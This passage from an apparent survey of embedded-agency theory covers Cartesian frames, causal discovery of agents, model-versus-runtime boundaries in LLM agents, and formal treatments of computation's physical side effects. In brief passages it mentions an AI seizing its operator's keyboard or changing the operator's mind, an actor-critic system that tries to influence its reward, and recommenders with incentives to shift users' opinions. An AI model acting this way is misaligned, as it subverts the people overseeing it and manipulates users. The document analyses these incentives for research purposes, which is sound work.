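Each of these models puts a boundary around the person, whether at a fixed $\theta$, a stream of data or a request. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, John Wentworth argues that real people have no such boundary. His first example is an AI that learns what its operator wants from keyboard input. The AI might seize the keyboard, or a cat might walk across it. If programmers filter out the cat's typing, they might also remove strange but important messages from the operator. A microphone would have similar problems. He argues that nothing in the world corresponds exactly to a person's output channel, so making the AI uncertain about where the channel is doesn't help.

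There is also no clear way to separate the preferences a robot should learn from the rest of what a person wants. Choices made when drunk may count, since many people drink because, when sober, they want to be less inhibited for an evening. Hunger, age and company also change what people want, and different parts of a person want different things. Wentworth connects these cases to the problems that Demski and Garrabrant described for machines, and expects that patching them one at a time will produce a mess.

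The reply is that designers can stipulate what counts as the person's decision. A bank treats a signature as the customer's decision, with exceptions for fraud and duress, and needs no theory of where the customer ends. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that people do have output channels, but none that are tamper-proof. Another thought that a common-sense understanding of people would be enough. Wentworth answered that common sense doesn't help a machine whose objective is whatever comes from the keyboard, because that objective doesn't distinguish the operator's typing from the cat's.

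The reply seems right for much practical design. Engineers can choose a channel, protect it, and use a causal diagram to check whether the machine would gain by going around it. This gets harder as machines become more capable. The bank's rule works partly because its clerks cannot change what a customer wants, whereas a capable machine might. Stipulating a boundary also doesn't protect Bob from this influence, since he may type every word himself after the AI has changed his mind. Deciding whether the influence was legitimate requires a moral judgement about which ways of changing people's preferences are acceptable, and a better mathematical account of the boundary between Bob and his surroundings would not provide one.

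## Deciding which part of a system is the agent

In every causal model so far, the modeller had already drawn the agent's boundary. The agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds was whatever chose the moves, and both players in the off-switch game came with a list of actions. Assuming a boundary does no harm when the agent is a robot in a grid, but it is harder to draw one around a company, a learning program whose parts train one another, or a language model that writes notes to a file and reads them back.

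Researchers have tried to derive the boundary in two ways. Work in agent foundations describes many possible boundaries in the same world and how they relate to each other. Researchers who work with causal diagrams propose experiments that should show where the agent is.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, presented the idea of a frame in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as

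$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

Here $A$ is a set of possible agents, meaning the ways the agent could choose to be, and $E$ is a set of possible environments. The dot is a function that takes an agent and an environment and returns the resulting world. A small frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each environment, and worlds as entries. The frame has no built-in inputs, outputs or time.

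Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. Its frame consists of the first two rows of this table, where *ur* is the world with an umbrella and rain, *ns* is the world with no umbrella and sun, and so on.

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| Umbrella if and only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* |
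| Umbrella if and only if it is sunny | *nr* | *us* |

An agent can *ensure* a property of the world if some row has that property in every entry. It can *prevent* the property if some row has it in no entry, and it *controls* the property if it can do both. With only the first two rows, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, but it doesn't control whether it stays dry, because without the umbrella it gets wet only if it rains.

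An agent can *observe* a property if, for any two options $a$ and $b$, it also has the option "$a$ if the property holds, and $b$ if it doesn't". The agent with two rows cannot observe rain, because it has no way to take the umbrella only when it rains. The third row supplies that option, but the definition covers each pair of options in both orders, so the agent also needs a fourth row that lets it take the umbrella only when it's sunny. With all four rows, it can observe rain. Under this definition, which does not mention sensors, observing rain means being able to act differently depending on whether it rains.

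It follows that an agent can never both observe and control the same property. If it could control the property, some option $a$ would guarantee it and some option $b$ would rule it out. If it could also observe the property, it would have the option "$b$ if the property holds, and $a$ if it doesn't". Under that option, the property would hold in any environment exactly when it didn't, which is a contradiction. A POMDP assumes from the start that observations and actions are different, but here a version of that distinction can be proved.

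Frames can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. Garrabrant adds a third column for a meteor that hits the earth before the agent is born. Every row has the same entry in that column. The agent no longer controls whether it has an umbrella, but it can still ensure that it has one unless the meteor hits. By the definition, it can also observe the meteor, for the odd reason that its options make no difference in that column.

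### Moving the boundary

Most of the theory is about how different frames on the same worlds are related. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, gives a simple example in the Alignment Newsletter. Alice and Bob can each press the same button. If the pair is treated as one agent, it has complete control over whether the button is pressed. If Alice alone is the agent, Bob is part of her environment, and she can ensure that the button is pressed but can't stop Bob from pressing it.

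Garrabrant and colleagues call this change *externalizing*, because it moves some of an agent's choices into the environment. If $X$ and $Y$ are the options of two team members and $Z$ is the rest of the world, the team's frame has agent $X \times Y$ and environment $Z$, while the first member's frame has agent $X$ and environment $Y \times Z$. The other basic way to make a subagent is *committing*, in which the agent gives up some of its options and the environment stays the same. In their example, a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road commits to not taking the country road. They prove that committing and then externalizing can produce every subagent.

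The same operation can represent time. Suppose Alice plays white in a chess game against Bob. If the agent is Alice over the whole game, she cannot observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. If the modeller externalizes her first move, the agent is Alice from her second move onward, who can observe Bob's first move. Externalizing each of her moves as the game goes on leaves an agent that controls less and observes more.

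A modeller changes the level of description by replacing each world with a less detailed one. In another example from *Cartesian Frames*, someone decides whether to ask for chocolate. The four environments differ in whether the available fruit is an apple or an orange and in whether there is also chocolate. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the apple and orange columns become identical and the four environments reduce to two.

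Such simplifications can lose important information. In the button example, the worlds record only whether the button has been pressed. Shah points out that Alice's and Bob's separate frames then don't determine the frame for the pair, since a third person might also be able to press it. The separate frames would determine the pair's frame if the worlds also recorded who pressed the button.

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians already used to generalize matrices, ordered sets and other structures. The ways of combining frames correspond closely to the operations of linear logic. Garrabrant gave Chu spaces a new name because he interpreted them as agents, which led him to ask different questions.

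Each frame on its own is as dualistic as a POMDP. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the agent in any given frame is "formally separate from the environment" and chooses freely among its options. So frames drop the assumption of fixed channels but still assume a free policy. They also add a way to compare one boundary between agent and environment with another.

Shah thought this was real progress, because people in AI safety had discussed for some time where to draw the line around an agent, and he knew of no good formal treatment before this one. He also liked the account of observation. But he warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network, and noted that frames cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws, because frames take choice as basic. In one deliberately unnatural example of his, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight,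 the ice sheets melt or don't, and the world ends up hot, neutral or cool. This is a valid frame, so the mathematics does not distinguish agents from things that merely have more than one possible state. The 2021 paper also leaves probabilities for later work, so the theory describes an agent's options but not how it should choose among them.

### An experiment for finding agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm would pass this test because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The atmosphere would fail, and so would a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would not change size if the pipe were wider.

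Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, and it ends up in the square it chose ($X$) with probability $p = 0.75$ and in the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

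$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, so that $q = 0.1$, these numbers swap and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if the floor becomes so slippery that $p = 0.25$.

An ordinary causal graph of this situation is $D \to X \to U$. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. Here $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde{X}$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be. Influence diagrams leave out the policy, but a mechanised graph includes it as a node that other nodes can affect. Arrows can also run between mechanisms.

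The discovery procedure starts without knowing which variable is a decision.

1. *Find the arrows.* The experimenter varies one node while holding all the others fixed except a second one, and checks whether the second one responds. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the location of the cheese, so arrows run from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$.
2. *Check whether the variable matters for its own sake.* The experimenter cuts the effects of that variable on everything else. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. The variable $U$ has no further effects to cut, so the arrow from $\tilde{U}$ survives.
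3. *Check whether the policy responds because of its consequences.* The experimenter cuts the effects of the mouse's choice. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is, and the arrow from $\tilde{U}$ disappears.
4. *Label the variables.* An arrow that survives step 2 and disappears in step 3 is called terminal. It runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. The only terminal arrow here is $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$, so $D$ is a decision, $U$ is what it optimizes, and $X$ is neither.

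Most of this method comes from existing work on causal discovery. In 2002, Philip Dawid drew nodes for the parameters of each variable but did not consider arrows between them. Causality researchers often assume that mechanisms do not respond to one another, as when the law relating altitude to temperature stays the same from country to country. Kenton and colleagues treat failures of that assumption as evidence of an agent.

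### Two diagrams that were wrong

The procedure matters for analysing incentives because a diagram with the wrong boundary can hide an incentive that the system has. Many reinforcement learning systems combine a critic, which predicts the reward of each action, with an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. Paul Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. That diagram shows no incentive to influence the reward, although in practice the system tries to influence it. The discovery procedure finds two agents, the actor and the critic. The incentive test applies only to a single decision-maker, but the expected incentive appears if the modeller describes the system in less detail, as one agent.

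The other case is the redesigned recommendation system, which is rewarded for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions. Everitt and colleagues had concluded from its diagram that the system had no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that this depends on how the model was made. If its designers trained it on past clicks, a change in how posts influence people would change the predicted clicks, and so the posts the system learns to show. The mechanised graph then has a path from the way people's opinions change to the system's policy. If the predictions came from another procedure, that path may be absent, but the original diagram looks the same in both cases.

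Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis based on ordinary diagrams is reliable only if no mechanism other than an agent's policy responds to other mechanisms. This somewhat weakens the case for standard causal models, because conclusions drawn from them can depend on facts the diagrams leave out, although the correction also used causal graphs.

### What the experimenter must supply

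Someone has to list the procedure's variables beforehand, specify how to measure and set each one, and say which are mechanisms.

The experiments are also demanding. The experimenter has to change where the cheese tends to be and let the mouse find out, for instance by repeating the trial until its behaviour settles, because moving the cheese once shows only whether the mouse gets lucky. To prove that the procedure always recovers the correct diagram, Kenton and colleagues assume that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like, and that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently. Under weaker conditions the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions. All of this is easiest to arrange in a simulation.

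The proof also requires different agents to have different utilities, which rules out the assistance game. When Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to a person and a robot that share a reward, it wrongly merges them into a single agent. In another of their examples, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. The first agent can gain only through its policy's influence on the second agent's policy. The procedure misclassifies the first agent's decision as an ordinary variable, because the proof assumes that agents do not use such influence. So although the graph includes the policy, the guarantee covers only agents that pursue their goals through their actions.

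A comment on the authors' summary post, also called *Discovering Agents*, argues that the formalism gives no rule for telling mechanisms from ordinary variables. A person can change policy in response to a single event, so a policy need not stay fixed while other things vary. The commenter adds that a mechanism nobody can set or observe separately exists only in the modeller's imagination. The objection is strongest for people and other reflective agents, and weakest for simulated systems, where a programmer can set every mechanism directly.

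### Whether agency depends on the frame

The choice of variables can change what counts as a decision. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint that determines how someone builds a thermometer, which determines whether the reading is correct. If a modeller includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out the reading instead.

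The three models are consistent with each other because each shows part of how a designer produced an accurate thermometer. A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For the same reason, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is.

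Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize from such cases in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on some prior choice. One can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so. Whether a fixed rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive depends on whether any change in output counts as adaptation or only a change in the rule. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame to later work.

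Abel and colleagues are right that someone must choose a frame, but it does not follow that the choice is arbitrary. Once someone has fixed the variables and the possible interventions, whether the system adapts is a question of fact. A broken thermostat that sets the same temperature whatever the experimenter changes has no goal by Kenton and colleagues' test. The purpose of an inquiry also narrows the choice. Someone who wants to know how an installed thermostat will react to new wiring should leave its designers out of the analysis. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame.

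In *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept that agency is relative to a frame and add that it comes in degrees. Systems differ in how quickly and how well they adapt, and in how many kinds of change they can adapt to. In their example, a man whose lawn sprinkler breaks has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

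### Reading a machine as a POMDP solver

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether someone could consistently describe a physical machine as having beliefs and a goal. The machine has an internal state $m$, receives inputs, and produces an output that depends only on $m$. An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map $\psi$ that assigns each internal state a belief about the POMDP's hidden states. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one Bayes' rule gives, and the machine's output must always be the best action given its belief. They define an agent as a machine together with such an interpretation.

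Their example comes from a POMDP that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number from 0 to 1, which the interpretation treats as the probability that the hidden state is 1. When the number is at least 0.1188, the machine outputs action 2. Suppose the number is 0.5. In Sondik's POMDP, action 2 then leads to hidden state 1 with probability 0.45, and the chance of receiving input 1 is 0.9 in hidden state 1 and 0.4 in hidden state 2. If the machine does receive input 1, Bayes' rule gives

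$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = 0.648$$

and the machine's own formula for its next state, which does not mention beliefs, also gives 0.648.

When a model's state is the entire universe, the agent's physical bits need not be consistent with its policy. Biehl and Virgo use only standard POMDP theory to require that the two match.

Their definition is broad enough to include a rock, though, since a machine with only one possible output solves a trivial POMDP with one hidden state and one action. The hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and need not exist in the world, and the machine's model of its surroundings can be wrong. The definition also ignores how the machine came about, so a policy that has stopped learning can be an agent under it even if it isn't under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But a machine that only approximates Bayes' rule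 doesn't qualify. Biehl and Virgo take the machine's boundary, inputs and outputs as given, and leave open how to find the machine within a larger universe.

### Language models with tools and memory

Developers usually turn a language model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Sainburg and Weinreb, 2026) describes such a system as a learned core that produces text and an engineered runtime that acts on it. The runtime assembles the prompt, stores memories, runs the tools, enforces permissions, and decides when to retry or stop. The paper calls the interface between core and runtime the Cartesian cut. Unlike Cartesian separation, this cut divides what most people would call the agent.

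A modeller can therefore draw the agent's boundary in several places, and the problems discussed so far look different depending on the choice.

| What the agent includes | Its actions | If it edits its stored memories | If it edits its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Producing text | It changes its environment | It changes its environment |
| The model and its memory | Tool calls, messages and text | It changes itself | It changes its environment |
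| The model, its memory and the runtime | What the tools do | It changes itself | It changes itself |

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) uses the boundary in the middle row. Its agent uses the underlying model to choose each action from the latest observation and the current contents of its memory, and a separate function then updates the memory. (*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* also adds internal states to a POMDP, and it too assumes the boundary from the start.)

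Cartesian frames can represent all three rows, but they provide no criterion for choosing among them. For example, a modeller who starts with the whole system and externalizes the runtime's choices gets the model as a subagent.

The causal test gives more guidance. Suppose a developer swaps what two tools do and updates their descriptions in the prompt. If the system now calls the other tool, it has adapted, even though nobody has retrained the model. A language model differs in this way from a simple policy that has stopped learning, and MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. Now suppose the runtime keeps supplying the old descriptions. The same model calls the wrong tool, at least until it notices the results. Whether the system adapts depends on both the model and the runtime, which is a reason to count both as part of the agent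 when predicting how a deployed system will behave.

Sainburg and Weinreb's account of such systems supports the same conclusion. They report that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on the format of its prompts and memories and on its rules for stopping and retrying. Testing the model with a poor runtime can therefore underestimate what it could do with a better one.

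*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) takes a stricter view, holding that true agency requires internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. A language model whose goals and stopping rules are all in the runtime would lack true agency by this standard. But if the runtime counts as part of the agent, those structures are internal, so the standard cannot be applied until someone has decided where the agent's boundary lies.

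The split between model and runtime is also changing. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, and the models learn which tool to use, what to remember, how to recover from errors and when to stop. Companies may sell the model and runtime as one product, which hides the split from users. Sainburg and Weinreb expect more control to move into the model unless people deliberately resist it. They think this could make agents more robust, but it would also make them harder to oversee, because developers can read and change a stopping rule in the runtime but have to infer a learned one from the model's behaviour.

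## An agent whose computing has physical effects

Wherever a modeller draws an agent's boundary, whatever lies inside it has to run on hardware that uses power and gives off heat. Standard models leave this out because they assume that thinking takes no time and has no side effects. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) invented a game to show what this assumption excludes, and stated that a standard way of scoring agents cannot represent the game.

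In the Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The box lets each agent take one. An agent can take all ten by cracking the box open, but first it has to reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. This takes an enormous amount of computation. The box also contains a thermometer, and it destroys all the prizes if it detects too much heat coming from the agent. The agent therefore gets 1 for taking the permitted prize, 10 for cracking the box, and 0 for either if it has overheated.

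### The Legg–Hutter measure

The scoring method comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, their agent is just a policy $\pi$, a function from histories to actions or their probabilities. An environment $\mu$ is a similar function that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent's score is

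$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so simple environments count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score, while the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one complicated environment.

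Soares's claim follows from the fact that the formula contains nothing about how the agent computes its actions. Suppose one program cracks the box by reversing the hash by brute force, another has the answer stored in memory, and the two would give the same output after every possible history. They implement the same function $\pi$, so $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the same for both in every environment, and so is the total score. But in the game the first program overheats and gets 0, while the second gets 10. To reproduce this difference, an environment would have to give the two programs different rewards after identical histories and actions. Random rewards don't help, because both programs would still have the same average.

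The proof depends on the heat varying between programs. If every program that could crack the box overheated, an environment that always gave a reward of 0 for cracking it would describe the game correctly. Soares notes that whether a clever agent can find the answer without overheating depends on its hardware and surroundings.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their definition of intelligence. They say that adding resource limits would be "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that the definition doesn't need to mention limits if they are an unavoidable part of reality, and that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. By their definition, even an enormous look-up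 table could be intelligent, because what matters is how well something works.

This is a reasonable view of what "intelligence" means. But it assumes that an efficient agent and an inefficient one with the same outputs work equally well, and in the Heating Up game they don't.

### Heat as one more observation

Soares announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a post also called *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015). A commenter, benjyhirsch, suggested that the old framework could handle the game if the computer had heat sensors and the agent observed their readings. The agent could then learn from experience which actions lead to which readings, much as people learn about their own bodies.

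Soares replied that the Legg–Hutter measure has no channel through which the agent's heat can affect the environment. The game depends on this effect, and sensors only bring information in. Soares agreed that an agent with a high score might succeed if someone added such a channel, but saw no reason to expect it, because the measure does not test for this ability. Adding the channel also breaks an assumption behind the proofs that such agents behave well. Soares thought that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, would almost certainly fail, because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps.

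The suggestion would work for an agent whose heat depended only on which action it chose, because the agent could learn from its sensors how much heat each action produces. But when heat depends on how the agent arrives at its choice, the agent has to be able to choose how much to compute.

Adding heat to the agent's outputs is not enough either, because the model must also be restricted to outputs that some program on the actual machine can produce. Suppose each output consists of an action and an amount of heat. The Legg–Hutter measure allows every function from histories to outputs, so one possible agent always cracks the box and emits no heat, even if no machine could do this. An ideal agent would pick that output, but its hardware would still heat up.

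In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth dismisses as far-fetched the example of an agent that avoids computing to limit its heat, and says that similar situations almost never occur in practice. Wyeth expects a small modification of AIXI to fix or at least patch its problems with embeddedness. Few agents will encounter a box with a thermometer, but an ordinary robot that drains its battery by planning has a similar problem.

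### Scoring programs on a given machine

Twenty years before Soares's paper, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), had proposed judging programs instead of functions. A program $l$ runs on an architecture $M$, which executes a limited number of instructions in each time step and then outputs an action. If the program has not finished thinking, the output may be no action at all. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that the machine can run:

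$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs for the machine, and $V$ is the program's average utility over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, weighted by their probability.

This definition accounts for delay. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that always finds the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long, so it loses on time. In another example, three decision procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is 6 seconds away, the best program runs only the second procedure. If each second of delay instead reduces the decision's value by a fixed amount, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after that reduction.

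But the model still leaves out heat. Russell and Subramanian calculate a program's value in two steps. They first work out which actions it outputs at each time, and then what those actions do to the environment. If one program runs the processor at full power for a minute, another sits idle for a minute, and both then output the same action, they have the same value.

A modeller can fix this without changing the definition. The architecture already turns each step of the program into an output, so the modeller can include the heat from that step in the output and let the environment respond to the heat as well as the rest of the output. A program can then emit only the heat that its own computation causes, a restriction that the Legg–Hutter measure lacks. With this restriction, the Heating Up game becomes an ordinary problem of finding the best program.

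If the designers know the hash in advance, the best program stores the answer. They can rule this out by averaging over many boxes with different hashes, so that the machine's memory cannot hold all the answers.

### Each computation as an action

Another remedy treats thinking as one of the agent's actions. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a metalevel decision process, an MDP that models deliberation. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are computations that change those beliefs. One further action ends deliberation, and the agent then acts on its current beliefs. The agent is rewarded for the quality of its final choice and penalized for the computations it uses. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the approach to work from 1968 by James Matheson and by I. J. Good, who wanted to use it to control search in chess.

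Hay and his co-authors assign every computation the same cost, which they call a simplification. A fixed cost would be wrong for the Heating Up game, where the first units of heat do no harm and the last one makes the agent lose everything. But they mention that a modeller can impose a budget by including the total cost so far in the state. Heat can be included in the same way.

Suppose that reversing the hash means searching four equal batches of inputs, and that the answer is equally likely to be in each. Searching a batch adds one unit of heat, and the box destroys the prizes when the agent reaches three units. A pause removes one unit, but the delay costs the agent 0.4. Let $W(h,n)$ be the value of having $h$ units of heat after $n$ failed batches. If $h$ is 0 or 1, searching another batch is safe, and

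$$W(h,n) = \max\left\{\,1,\;\; \frac{10}{4-n} + \frac{3-n}{4-n}\,W(h+1,n+1),\;\; W(h-1,n) - 0.4\,\right\}$$

The agent can take one prize, search another batch, or, if there is heat to lose, pause. At two units of heat, another search would bring the value to 0, so the agent should take one prize or pause.

If pausing is impossible, the agent should settle for one prize after two failed batches. Its position is then worth $\tfrac{1}{3}(10) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) = 4$ before the second batch and $\tfrac{1}{4}(10) + \tfrac{3}{4}(4) = 5.5$ at the start. If pausing is possible, the agent can search all four batches safely. It finds the answer without a pause half the time, after one pause a quarter of the time, and after two pauses the remaining quarter, for an average of $10 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 9.7$.

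| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| Take one prize immediately | 1 |
| Search without pausing until the answer turns up | 5 |
| Search at most two batches, then settle for one prize | 5.5 |
| Search, pausing whenever another batch would set off the thermometer | 9.7 |

So a standard decision process can represent the game, and existing theory can be used to work out what the agent should do. This answers Soares's question about how to identify what an agent "could have" done, but only by stipulation, because the modeller has to list the available computations. The modeller must also supply the heat each one produces, the probability of each result, and the rate at which the machine cools.

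A further stipulation is that choosing between computations produces no heat, including the planning needed to work out that two batches are safe and a third is not. If this planning produced one unit of heat and the agent could not pause, it could safely search only one batch, and the value would fall from 5.5 to 3.25. A modeller can list planning as another computation, but then something has to decide whether to plan.

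Russell and Subramanian had already raised this difficulty, objecting that decisions about what to compute also take time and are often harder than the original decision. They therefore optimized over whole programs, which designers can control. A designer can work out beforehand, on another computer, that the agent should stop after two batches, so the program only has to follow that rule. Following the rule still produces some heat, which the modified version of bounded optimality includes.

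### Letting the universe compute the agent

In the repaired model, someone still has to specify how computing affects the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed this requirement by making the agent's computation part of the environment's computation. The paper reaches its final equation in stages.

They began by combining the Legg–Hutter measure with Russell's bounded optimality and allowing the agent to rewrite itself. At each step the agent's current policy $\pi_t$ outputs an action $a_t$ and the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that it will use next, much like the two-part actions that Everitt and colleagues later used. It has a fixed number of computation steps and a fixed amount of memory in which to do this. The value of a policy is

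$$V(\pi_t, ao_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}\,a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\, u(ao_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, ao_{1:t})\Big]$$

In this equation, $ao_{<t}$ is the history of actions and observations before step $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each observation. The utility function $u$ scores histories, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The policy's only input is the latest observation, so the agent can remember anything else only by writing it into its next policy.

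Orseau and Ring then moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, an arrangement they call space embedding. The agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it gets. For example, people might upgrade the code, or an accident might damage it. Actions and observations no longer need separate channels, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly.

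This weakens what one can prove about any agent. For every agent there is an environment that recognizes its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, but gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. Space embedding drops the assumptions of fixed channels and a free policy, but it keeps the assumption of free computation, because an unlimited computer outside the universe still runs the agent's code.

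The last stage, space-time embedding, removes that computer. In the previous stage the agent's policy gave the probability of each proposal, and the environment gave the probability of what followed. If the environment also runs the policy, both are probabilities of what the universe does next, and Orseau and Ring merge them into one:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

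The equation has no actions or observations. The only choice is the agent's initial string, $\pi_1$, of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits, and the universe determines what happens after that. The equation doesn't need a time limit, since the universe also determines how much computing the agent can do.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The designer fills in a square of cells, and the utility is 1 at each step while a certain pattern inside, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and the agent may have to learn about its surroundings to avoid the gliders. The agent can drift away from its original cells, and its boundary may blur or disappear. After the first step, $\pi_t$ is the part of the universe that the utility function depends on, which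 can be the whole universe.

For the Heating Up game, $\rho$ would describe the physics of the computer, thermometer and box, and $u$ would count prizes. Nobody would have to list computations or assign heat to them, because the heat would follow from the physics. This includes the heat from planning, since whatever does the planning is part of the initial bits. If $\rho$ matched the game's physics, the equation would reproduce the scores of the four programs in the table.

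When an embedded agent computes the consequences of its actions, the computing itself changes the world, so the agent seems to need a theory of self-reference. Orseau and Ring avoid needing one by comparing agents from outside. The best agent may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works in its environment. Orseau and Ring use only probability and expected utility, but apply them to the initial state of part of a universe instead of to actions.

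### Where the beliefs come from

Soares complains that this model explains little about how an agent should learn about its universe, because someone has to supply a distribution $\rho$ that already expresses our beliefs about that universe. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$". They suggest starting with a distribution that covers every computable possibility and biasing it with what people know.

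The complaint is fair if the aim is a general theory of learning from inside a universe. But any calculation of expected utility needs probabilities from somewhere, and the Legg–Hutter measure has a related weakness, because its weights depend on program length, which varies with the choice of universal computer. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, provided the computer was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Orseau and Ring leave open a distribution that Legg and Hutter had fixed only in part. For the Heating Up game, though, an engineer could measure how the computer heats up and would not need a prior over all possible universes.

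Wyeth and Hutter's doubt, that the model assumes too little to be a useful theory, is harder to answer. The equation ranks initial programs but gives almost no information about what a good one is like. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI the equation might be a step backward from Russell's definition, because it hides the loop of actions and observations and makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, partly because a program can approximate it more closely the longer the program runs. But this agent, too, has unlimited computation, which they call a serious limitation, so it doesn't help with the problem of the heat that computing produces.

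In a proposal close to Orseau and Ring's, another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, Pentashagon, imagined AIXI without outputs, running on a machine whose computations have side effects and choosing among those side effects. Soares answered that AIXI without actions only makes predictions and would never learn to manage side effects, but agreed that picking a program for such a machine is a good way to study the problem. Predicting what one program will do is straightforward in principle, but an agent comparing its options has to consider computations other than the one it is running.

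In Orseau and Ring's equation, a designer outside the environment makes that comparison. An agent playing the Heating Up game could not use the equation in the same way, because evaluating the candidate programs would set off the thermometer.

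## An agent too small to model its world

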